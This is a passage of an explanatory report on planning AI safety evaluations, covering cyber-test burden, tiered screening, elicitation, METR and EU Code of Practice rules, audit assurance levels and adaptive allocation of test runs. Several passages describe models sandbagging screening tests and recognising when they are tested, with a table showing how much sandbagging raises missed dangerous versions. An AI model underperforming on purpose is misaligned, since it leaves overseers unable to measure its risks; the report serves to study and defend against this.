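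Burden also includes the cost of building the test. A test that costs $200,000 to build and $1,000 to run costs $201,000 if one developer uses it once, but only $3,000 per model if an institute uses it on 100 models. Sharing a test can therefore turn one of the most burdensome options into the least burdensome.

Mougan and colleagues would judge the burden of a test by the developer's size and resources, and by how far its constraints are self-imposed. A five-person start-up could reasonably object to a $40,000 test that a large developer would hardly notice. A company that announces a launch in three days has a weaker objection to a three-week test, because it chose the date. However, a dangerous model from a start-up can do as much damage as one from a large company, so a developer's small size is a better reason to help it pay for a test than to excuse it from testing.

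### Three tests for one cyber risk

In the paper's worked example, a malicious actor uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three existing sets of tests in which a model works through tasks in a closed environment.

| Evaluation method | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit flaws that researchers planted, after seeing the relevant section of code | Low: self-contained, with a simple loop for repeated attempts |
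| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of attack tasks in conditions closer to a security expert's work | Higher: evaluators must set up and coordinate several systems |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest, because of the number of tasks |

HonestCyberEval gives the model a lot of help, including the location of the flaw. A model that still cannot exploit the flaw will probably not find and exploit one alone. Success is much less informative, since real attackers have to find the flawed lines themselves. BountyBench has tasks at many levels of difficulty, so it can show how far a model gets and where it fails. CyberGym has more tasks, which makes its results more statistically reliable.

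Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method is on the frontier at some level of effectiveness. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. This sounds sensible, but the paper gives no monetary costs and no measure of how much each test reveals, so the three methods' positions on the frontier rest on its authors' judgement. One author, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval. The case covers one kind of attack and leaves out others, such as code-breaking.

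The right starting point also depends on the model. OpenAI already considers Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so testing it on HonestCyberEval wouldn't teach anyone much. The planner should start with CyberGym or a harder evaluation.

The paper leaves three questions open for researchers: how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective, and how to make evaluations cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who publish a new test to report its effectiveness and burden alongside those of existing tests, which would at least let planners draw the frontier from data. Until researchers answer these questions, regulators have some freedom, because EU courts generally allow authorities discretion in complex technical assessments.

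### Tiered evaluation

Using HonestCyberEval first and a harder test only if needed is an example of tiered evaluation. A planner following this method would

1. run a screening evaluation, which is cheap and easier than the real task;
2. stop if the model clearly fails, because it is then unlikely to manage the real task;
3. move to a more realistic test, with more time and better tools, if the model succeeds, the result is unclear or the screening test is saturated; and
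4. continue until the risk estimate is reliable enough to act on.

The savings can be large. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a model a year, two of them dangerous. Screening costs 1 unit per version and a full evaluation costs 20. Screening catches 95% of dangerous versions and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, while a full evaluation is always correct.

Giving every version a full evaluation costs 20 × 20 = 400 a year. Under the tiered plan, screening all 20 versions costs 20. On average, it flags 1.9 of the two dangerous versions and 3.6 of the 18 safe ones. Full evaluations of those 5.5 versions cost 110, for a total of 130. The developer misses an average of 0.1 dangerous versions a year, or one every ten years.

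If a unit costs $2,000, the tiered plan saves $540,000 a year but misses an average of 0.1 dangerous versions a year. It therefore pays off only if each missed version does less than $5.4 million of damage on average. For catastrophic risks, the plan would cost more than it saves.

Screening can be enough even for a catastrophic risk if the model was already very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose a dangerous version would cause $1 billion of damage and, as in the example, one version in ten is dangerous. A version that passes screening still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, so its expected damage is about $6.9 million, and a $40,000 full evaluation is clearly worthwhile. If only one version in 10,000 were dangerous, the expected damage from a version that passes would be about $6,250, and the full evaluation would cost more than it could save. Planners should therefore rely on screening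 mainly for models that are well behind those already known to be dangerous.

These figures assume that the screening test works as well as the planner thinks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. This is partly because testers can fail to bring out what the model can do (weak elicitation) and the model can underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The table shows how the example changes if weak elicitation cuts the catch rate to 70%, or if one of the two dangerous versions always sandbags in the screening test. The last row shows a stricter screening test, which flags a version at a lower score.

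| Plan | Dangerous versions caught by screening | Full evaluations a year | Cost a year | Dangerous versions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every version | None screened | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Tiered, as planned | 95% | 5.5 | 130 | 0.1 |
| Tiered, with weak elicitation | 70% | 5 | 120 | 0.6 |
| Tiered, with one version sandbagging | 47.5% | 4.55 | 111 | 1.05 |
| Tiered, stricter (50% false alarms) | 99% | 11 | 240 | 0.02 |

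Weak elicitation multiplies the number of missed dangerous versions by six, and sandbagging multiplies it by more than ten. Both also make the plan cheaper, because fewer versions go on to full evaluation, so a manager who looked only at spending would see an improvement. If the sandbagging version could also fool the full evaluation, even the most expensive plan would miss one dangerous version a year.

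The developer could not detect the problem from its own records either. Only versions that screening flags get a full evaluation, so the records contain no dangerous versions that screening missed. To estimate the real miss rate, the developer would have to fully evaluate some of the versions that passed. With weak elicitation, 15 versions pass each year, including an average of 0.6 dangerous ones. Fully evaluating three of the 15 each year would cost 60 and find a dangerous one about once every eight years. One developer would learn very slowly this way, but an institute that pooled results from 20 such developers would find two or three a year.

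### Matching the effort to the attacker

Better elicitation makes an evaluation less likely to miss a capability, but it takes skilled people a lot of time, and some scenarios need less of it than others. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template begins with risk scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the attack, tests the model on them, and shows that the testing was good enough to support the conclusion.

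Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the scenarios that need the least sophisticated abilities. In their main example, a person with technical skills but no security training uses a model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer measures whether the model raises that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model cannot help even with this, Goemans and colleagues think it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere, and the developer can skip the harder scenarios.

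This shortcut saves a lot of testing, but models can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one. A model might give beginners poor explanations and still save an expert hours of reading code. A developer who relies on the shortcut should therefore test at least one scenario with an expert attacker. The template also covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model quickly, which would not work for a model that anyone can download.

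Evaluators should match the effort they put into elicitation (drawing out the model's capabilities) to the attacker in the scenario. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, evaluators should give the model tools and software for working through many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further) on relevant examples. They should keep improving the setup until further work brings little benefit.

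For example, suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 25% of a set of hacking tasks. The model being tested solves 12% with ordinary prompts, 30% with good tools, and 45% after fine-tuning. A beginner typing into a chatbot would use ordinary prompts, so the 12% result applies and is below the threshold. Weeks of fine-tuning would add nothing to the assessment of that scenario. But a criminal group with its own programmers could build good tools and reach 30%, a danger the planner would miss by testing only with ordinary prompts.

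These categories depend on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download it, the criminal group can fine-tune it too, and the 45% figure applies. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a closed model could leak after release, so it may be wise to test some closed models as if they were open.

Even the best elicitation can fall short of a national intelligence agency's. Goemans and colleagues note that such an agency may have private collections of software flaws to train the model on, which evaluators lack. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this gap. In the example, a planner might lower the threshold from 25% to 15%.

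Fine-tuning is also their main defence against sandbagging, because training a model on successful solutions should make it hard for the model to keep hiding the ability. This can fail if the example solutions are poorly suited to the model. In 2024 they considered current models very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately, and treated sandbagging as a minor issue for misuse risks. That assumption is less safe now that models more often recognise when they are being tested.

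### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how a developer could turn tiered evaluation into a policy. It is a fill-in-the-blanks draft for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. These companies can rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold.

The company's models must score below a general capability threshold on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They must also score below pre-hazard thresholds on cheap tests of skills related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have specially trained its models on chemical or biological data, because a small model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous without doing well on general tests.

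METR leaves the thresholds blank but lists scores to compare them with, including these.

| Area | Example of a cheap test | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | ProtocolQA | GPT-4o 57.4%, human experts 79% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | BioLP-Bench | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

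The pre-hazard thresholds should be well below the scores of both human experts and the comparison models. A company might choose 45% for ProtocolQA and 15% for BioLP-Bench. If its new model scored 40% and 17%, the company could no longer rely on cheap tests, because the model has to be below every threshold and its BioLP-Bench score is too high. The company also forecasts how much computing it would take to reach the thresholds, and discusses the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives it time to prepare for the more expensive stage.

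In that stage, the company looks for tasks that its model cannot do but that anyone with the dangerous capability could. It has to show that the model still fails after the kind of determined effort a malicious actor with a full copy might make to get it to succeed. This standard is stricter than the one Goemans and colleagues apply to unskilled attackers, because it covers the case where somebody steals the model. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities the company can rule out. For any that remain, the company must put protections in place or stop development and deployment until it has.

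Some large developers use a similar sequence. Under Microsoft's policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company first tests its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, long-context reasoning and software engineering. It then uses a deeper assessment to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability and to rate the risk from low to critical.

METR's comparison models date mostly from 2024, and the template defines the frontier by the models of early 2024. If that definition stays fixed, more and more ordinary models will need full evaluation. A company could avoid this by raising the thresholds whenever the best models improve, but it could then call a dangerous model "pre-frontier" just because its competitors' models were even more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to update the general threshold using newer models whose full evaluations were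 reassuring, and to tie the pre-hazard thresholds to human experts, whose abilities change much less.

### When to test again

An evaluation gradually goes out of date, and METR's template has two rules for repeating it, which apply only to the more expensive stage. The company evaluates any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. The company also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, because better prompts, tools and further training can improve a model without a new large training run.

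Which rule applies first depends on how fast the company's effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months to quadruple, so the six-month rule applies first. With steady growth, the compute rule applies first only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, which means quadrupling in less than six months. The compute rule still matters for companies that grow more slowly, because growth often comes in jumps. Two months after an evaluation, a single new training run could use ten times as much compute as the last one.

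The compute rule compares each new model with the last one the company evaluated, even if it has trained others since. Otherwise a company could triple its compute twice, reaching nine times the compute of the model it last evaluated, without having to evaluate again.

A planner needs a separate rule for changes in what a model is allowed to do, because neither of these rules covers them. For example, letting a model run code on its own can immediately make it far more dangerous without any new training, and the next scheduled test might be five months away.

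### The EU's rules on depth

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes such a rule. The Code's testing rules are in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models that pose systemic risks. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

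The Code has two levels of testing, lighter evaluations and a full process. Developers run the lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, or a new tool. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens or deepens its assessment, or begins the full process.

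Developers must complete the full process before putting a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, add protections and start again. The Code sets much stricter requirements for evaluations in this process than for the lighter ones. The full-process evaluations must meet scientific standards and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and the model must have tools like those its users will have. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most risks and evaluation methods.

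Outsiders can partly check whether developers follow the elicitation rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the rule with what eight developers have reported about their methods, such as how much computing they let a model use per task. This check relies on published reports, and a company may do more than it publishes.

The developer must repeat the full process if it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a significant change in how people use the model, and better test methods. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, for example by giving the model permission to run code, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches customers.

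Like METR's template, the Code sets a six-month limit, but only for a developer's most capable models. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

That last exception can save a lot of work, and it also frees the developer from bringing in outside evaluators for the risk in question. To use it, the developer compares the new model with a reference model that has already been through the full process with acceptable results. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight tests, apart from negligible error and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer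 must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would raise the risk.

For example, a developer might shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. If the smaller model scores 41% on a hacking test where the original scored 55%, and the safeguards are identical, the developer would learn very little from a second full assessment. The comparison does not work if the test is saturated, because two models that both score 99% could differ greatly on harder tasks.

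A weakness of the exception is that a model already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also be a reference model, even if it never went through the full process. The developer must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but that is less demanding than a full assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

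Smaller companies get simplified reporting and can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The Code therefore reduces their paperwork more than it reduces the depth of their tests, which is appropriate if a small company's model can do as much harm as a large one's. METR (2025) has since described a framework that uses the Code's two levels and defines what triggers a lighter or a full evaluation.

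### Who should build and run each test

Once planners have decided how thorough a test should be, they also need someone able to build it. Thurnherr and colleagues consider four arrangements. A public institute can develop an evaluation itself, develop it with contractors, or fund an independent group to develop it, and an AI company can develop its own.

They suggest first working out who has the expertise, money, model access and classified information needed to build the evaluation. The planner then chooses among these candidates by asking who would be quickest and who is independent enough for a risk of that importance. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the planner should ask whether a public body could detect a bad test. Their examples lead to different answers about who should build the evaluation.

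| Evaluation | What it requires | Recommended developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Rare expertise, possibly classified information, extensive access to the model | Public institutes |
| Whether a model's unclassified information helps people towards such weapons, in an uplift study | Biology expertise, but no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies |
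| Whether attackers can misuse a model for hacking through its normal interface | Security expertise, which exists inside and outside government | The same |

Where Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that companies build tests, they want those tests to be verifiable. A company has an interest in a test that its model passes, and outsiders can catch bias more easily in a set of questions they can rerun than in the judgement of in-house experts. Independent groups can have a similar conflict of interest if they depend on AI companies for contracts. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes negotiate access for these groups, which would make them less dependent on the companies.

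Their method gives only approximate answers. They assume that uplift studies are fairly cheap to develop, but participants' pay alone came to $160,000 in the earlier example, so the planner must consider who can afford to run the test as well as who can design it. Urgency can also override the other criteria. If a harm is close and no good test exists, they would give the job to whoever is fastest, which will sometimes be the company with the conflict of interest.

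Tiered evaluation makes better use of outside evaluators, who are scarce. In the earlier example, giving all 20 versions a full outside evaluation of 20 working days each would take 400 working days, which is more than a single team has in a year. The tiered plan needs about 110. The developer can run the 20 screening tests itself, since they are frequent and require few resources.

However, under this arrangement, whether an outsider examines the model depends on the developer's own test. A developer could avoid scrutiny by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, which would also reduce its costs. An outside body should therefore approve the screening test and its threshold before the developer has any results, and rerun some of the tests later. The company's internal auditors could do some of this checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*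 (2025) recommends that they set priorities by the company's main risks rather than rotate through its departments on a fixed schedule. Their work would include checking whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect the model's actual behaviour.

### Levels of assurance

A very thorough test gives the public little assurance if the developer ran it, chose what to report, and let nobody check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Auditors would examine a company's models, as well as how it protects its systems from theft, uses models internally and makes decisions about safety.

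| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
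| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels help a planner see what extra testing cannot achieve. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model can't help with biological weapons, but has only the company's word that the version it tested is the one customers will get. Doubling the number of tasks would not show whether the versions match, but inspecting the company's release records might settle the question in a day.

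Brundage and colleagues give no simple rule for matching levels to risks. Many of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or could sell audits, so they would benefit if demand for audits grew. But they also call for a body to supervise auditors and for alternatives to having the audited company pay, neither of which would make auditors' work easier. OpenAI's decision to let four outside groups work on its premises seems closer to AAL-2 than a few days of remote access would be, although a company that invites its assessors can also limit what they see.

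One proposal would have every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when an important one stops being true. If an auditor finds a model safe on the assumption that it has no internet access, that finding would expire the day the developer connects it. Periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, while automated monitoring would check for system changes that could invalidate a finding within days.

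## Distributing test runs within one use case

After choosing a test and deciding how thorough it should be, planners must divide the runs among its scenarios. Suppose an airline has an assistant that answers customers' questions, changes flights and cancels bookings. The airline has written 70 test scenarios but can do only 50 runs. Most benchmarks run every scenario equally often, but scenarios differ in how often the assistant fails and how much a failure matters. A customer may have to pay a fee if the assistant misstates the baggage allowance, but may miss a wedding if it wrongly cancels their booking.

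Adaptive allocation means using the results so far to choose which scenario to run next. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tried this on an airline assistant of this kind. Adaptive allocation found serious failures much faster than testing all scenarios equally, but a very simple rule achieved most of the improvement.

### The airline experiment

Fifty of the 70 scenarios come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's written policy. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury added the other 20. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as both the agent and the customer, and recorded 824 runs, with 6 to 17 per scenario. A run counts as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the booking system do not match a reference answer.

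Each scenario has a fixed impact score based on what the agent has to do. The score is 5 if the task includes an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a record and involves a payment or a confirmation, 3 if it changes a record without either, and 1 if it only looks something up. Every failure adds its scenario's impact score to a total, and the aim is to reach the highest total in a fixed number of runs.

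The researchers compared six policies for choosing the next scenario.

| Policy | Next scenario to run |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Each scenario in turn |
| Random | Any scenario, by chance |
| Failure rate | The one with the highest observed failure rate |
| Simple ranking | The one with the highest impact × observed failure rate |
| Thompson sampling | The one with the highest impact × a failure rate drawn at random from its plausible range |
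| Contextual Thompson sampling | As above, with the range also based on results from similar scenarios |

The failure-rate and simple-ranking policies pick a scenario at random 10% of the time so that they do not get stuck on the same scenarios. They also treat an untried scenario as if it always failed, which makes them more likely to pick it.

Testing each policy on a live agent would have been expensive, so the researchers replayed the recorded runs. They shuffled each scenario's results, and whenever a policy chose a scenario, it received the next result in the shuffled order. They did this with 30 different shuffles and used the same 30 for every policy. They also calculated the score of an "oracle" that knows all the results in advance and picks the best ones. This is the highest possible score, which no real policy could match.

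### Thompson sampling

The problem resembles that of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, who must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might be better. Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is one solution. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard version, which uses a Beta distribution to describe what the planner believes about each machine. In the airline's tests, each scenario is a machine and a failure is a payout.

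A Beta distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Both start at 1, which makes every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Each failure adds 1 to *a* and each pass adds 1 to *b*:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + 1, b) after a failure, or Beta(a, b + 1) after a pass.

The distribution has a mean of a / (a + b) and gets narrower as results accumulate. In each round, the planner draws one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact, and runs the scenario with the highest product.

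The three rounds below use invented draws and three invented scenarios: looking up a baggage allowance (impact 1), changing a flight (impact 3) and cancelling a booking (impact 5).

| Round | Lookup: draw × 1 | Change: draw × 3 | Cancellation: draw × 5 | Scenario run | Result | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 × 3 = 2.10 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | Change | Failure | Beta(2, 1) |
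| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 | 0.62 × 5 = 3.10 | Cancellation | Pass | Beta(1, 2) |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 | Change | Failure | Beta(3, 1) |

The estimated failure rate is now 75% for the flight change, 33% for the cancellation and 50% for the lookup. In the fourth round, Thompson sampling has about a 68% chance of selecting the flight change, 32% for the cancellation and 0.3% for the lookup. Except in its occasional random picks, the simple ranking would choose the flight change, because 3 × 100% is more than 5 × 0%. Thompson sampling is more likely than the simple ranking to return to the cancellation, because one pass is weak evidence that the agent handles cancellations well.

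Russo and colleagues give an example with more data. A gambler has played one machine 1,000 times and won 600, a second 1,000 times and won 400, and a third five times and won twice. If the gambler always played the machine with the best record, they would never learn whether the third is better than the first. If they occasionally picked a machine at random, they would pick the second as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling plays the first machine 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never.

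The contextual version also uses 17 features of each task, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. After every run, a statistical model predicts each scenario's failure rate from these features, and the prediction counts as much as two extra runs. If the model predicts that an untried scenario will fail 80% of the time, that scenario starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), with an average of 65% instead of 50%. After a failed cancellation, the next run may therefore test a similar, untried scenario.

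### What the policies found

The table shows each policy's points as a percentage of the oracle's.

| Policy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple ranking | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
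| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the contextual policy scored 215.4 points, about 3.5 times the 62.2 points for uniform testing. It scored higher because it found twice as many failures (about 44, compared with about 22) and because those failures were more serious, with an average impact of 4.9 compared with 2.9.

With 50 runs, the simple ranking was 10.1 points behind the contextual policy, the equivalent of two failures at the highest impact. With 100 runs, it was 7.3 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Thompson sampling had a large advantage only at intermediate budgets, with a lead of about 76 points at 300 runs. A planner with 50 or 100 runs could use the simple ranking, which needs only a spreadsheet, and lose very little.

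Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tested which parts of their method mattered. The task features helped only with 100 runs or fewer, because after that each scenario had enough results of its own. Removing the four features that determine the impact score made no significant difference, so the task features were not just repeating that score. None of the six policies used impact alone, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain required learning from results. If scenarios with an impact of 5 failed at the average rate, running only those would have earned about 42% of the oracle's points without any such learning.

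The statistical tests are also narrow in scope, because all 30 repetitions reshuffle the same 824 runs. A small p-value means that a result does not depend on the order of those runs, but the result might not hold for a different agent or set of scenarios.

### Repeated failures and faulty scenarios

The scoring system gives full points for every repeat of the same failure. If the agent always fails one cancellation scenario, ten runs of it earn 50 points. Running ten different cancellation scenarios once each might reveal four separate faults and earn only 20. Developers repairing the agent would prefer the second result, because they learn little from the tenth copy of a fault. With up to 17 recorded runs per scenario, a handful of scenarios that nearly always fail could have supplied all 44 of the contextual policy's failures. The paper's limitations section says that more failures need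 not mean more varied ones. A planner can correct for this by dropping a scenario after two or three failures until developers repair the fault.

Failures were also common in this experiment, at about 42% of the 824 runs, so the adaptive policies had plenty of data for choosing between scenarios. If every scenario failed in 1% of runs, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs, and the results would provide almost no basis for choosing one scenario over another. Newer agents may fail less often than GPT-4o, which would probably reduce the advantage of adaptive allocation.

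Some failures may be the benchmark's fault rather than the agent's. If a scenario's reference answer is wrong, a good agent fails every time, and an adaptive policy will keep running that scenario. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check for this on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received the transcript, company policy and reference answer for a failed run, and had to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Planners who use adaptive allocation should do this kind of check after a scenario's first failure, before running it again.

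Passes can be misleading too. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the correct outcome there is to leave the database unchanged. An adaptive policy would quickly stop assigning runs to such a scenario, even if the agent had not understood the request.

### Setting impact scores

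How well the policies work depends on their impact scores, which the researchers set by rule. A lookup scores 1 because it changes nothing. But if the assistant reads out a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the harm could be far worse than the harm from a wrongly changed flight, which scores 3. Thompson sampling would hardly ever run the address scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a poor impact score could lead a policy to neglect scenarios with serious consequences.

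On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst failure also counts as only five times as bad as the mildest. Yet a failure cost $50 for the refund assistant and $500,000 for the dosage assistant, 10,000 times as much. Planners could use estimated costs as impact scores, but then nearly all the runs would go to one or two scenarios. One solution is to give every scenario with a severe outcome a minimum number of runs and use the policy to distribute the rest.

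Impact scores also leave out exposure, which planners can include by multiplying each score by how often customers make that kind of request.

Runs can also differ in cost. The paper reports that the contextual policy found five times as many points per dollar as uniform testing, but that figure includes only the cost of the simulated customer, which was less than ten cents for 50 runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one pass through 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $180. The advantage per run is therefore better supported than the advantage per dollar. If some scenarios take many more steps than others, planners can divide each scenario's score by its expected cost before ranking.

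### Failure rates from uneven testing

Finding failures and estimating how common they are require different ways of allocating test runs. With uniform testing, 22 of 50 runs failed (44%), close to the rate in all 824 runs. With the contextual policy, 44 of 50 failed (88%), because the policy selected scenarios where it predicted failures. The agent was the same in both cases. A manager who saw only the 88% figure would think the assistant failed twice as often as it did. If the airline then tested the next version uniformly, the measured failure rate could fall by half even if the assistant had not improved.

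Calculating a separate rate for each scenario removes most of this error but introduces a smaller one in the opposite direction. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that under common adaptive methods, the observed average for each option tends to be too low. In the paper's simplest example, a planner runs two scenarios once each and gives a third run to whichever had the higher failure rate, or to the first if they tie. If both have a true failure rate of 50%, the observed rate for each will average 43.75%.

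This happens because the policy corrects overestimates of failure rates but not underestimates. A scenario that fails by chance gets more runs, which bring its estimate back towards the truth, while one that passes by chance gets fewer, so its estimate stays too low. In simulations with Thompson sampling, *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) found the same effect for every option. Nie and colleagues consider estimating rates from a separate set of data as one remedy. A planner can do this by using some runs to search for failures and others, chosen at random, to measure how common they are.

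The planner need not spread the measuring runs evenly either, as long as they fix the shares in advance and correct for them afterwards. Suppose an airline has 1,000 past requests, 800 routine and 200 complicated. Its assistant fails 2% of the routine ones and 50% of the complicated ones, so the overall failure rate is 11.6%. The airline can test and grade only 100 requests.

| How the airline chooses the 100 requests | Routine | Complicated | Typical error in the overall rate |
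|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | About 80 | About 20 | 3.2 points |
| In proportion to each group's size | 80 | 20 | 2.6 points |
| Neyman allocation | 53 | 47 | 2.1 points |

Neyman allocation gives each group a share of the tests proportional to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. For a failure rate *p*, that spread is √(p(1 − p)). Complicated requests get more tests than their size alone would give them because their results vary more. Pooling all the results without correcting for this would give a failure rate of 24.6%, more than twice the true figure. The airline can get an unbiased estimate by weighting the two groups' failure rates by their shares of all requests, 80% and 20%. A simple random sample would need about 228 requests to be as precise.

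The airline would not know the two failure rates beforehand, so real savings are smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated the spread by having a smaller model answer every question ten times and checking how often its answers agreed. On four question sets, their method needed an average of 22.9% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same precision. Two simpler adaptations of earlier methods did no better than random sampling. The questions tested knowledge, reasoning and image understanding and had clear correct answers, so the saving might differ for safety tests that need an expert's judgement. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to estimate the error during testing, which would help a planner notice if the smaller model was a poor guide.

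### The zero-failure bound

Many safety tests find no failures at all. This does not mean that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when *n* is large. Statisticians call it a one-sided 95% bound.

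| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the airline experiment, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed. Uniform testing used about a third of its runs on them and the contextual policy used only 2.8%, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count as a reduction in waste. But these scenarios had only 6 to 17 runs each, so the true failure rate could be as high as 39% for a scenario with 6 runs and 16% for one with 17. With 50 runs in total, at least 20 of the 70 scenarios would get none under any policy. They say that nobody should treat a scenario with few runs as verified safe.

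Combining scenarios gives a stronger bound, but only on their average failure rate. If all 70 scenarios pass five runs each, the planner has 350 clean runs and can conclude that the average failure rate is below about 0.9%. One scenario could still fail 45% of the time, which would be serious if it involved cancelling bookings.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and that the bound does not cover changed conditions. For a chatbot, 300 runs of one question provide little evidence of how it would handle the same question in different words.

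Developers often report zero failures without enough detail to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% might be rounded, and that some developers count tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, instead of independent runs. Readers need to know the number of runs, the number of failures and how the developer chose the test cases.

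### Estimating rare failures

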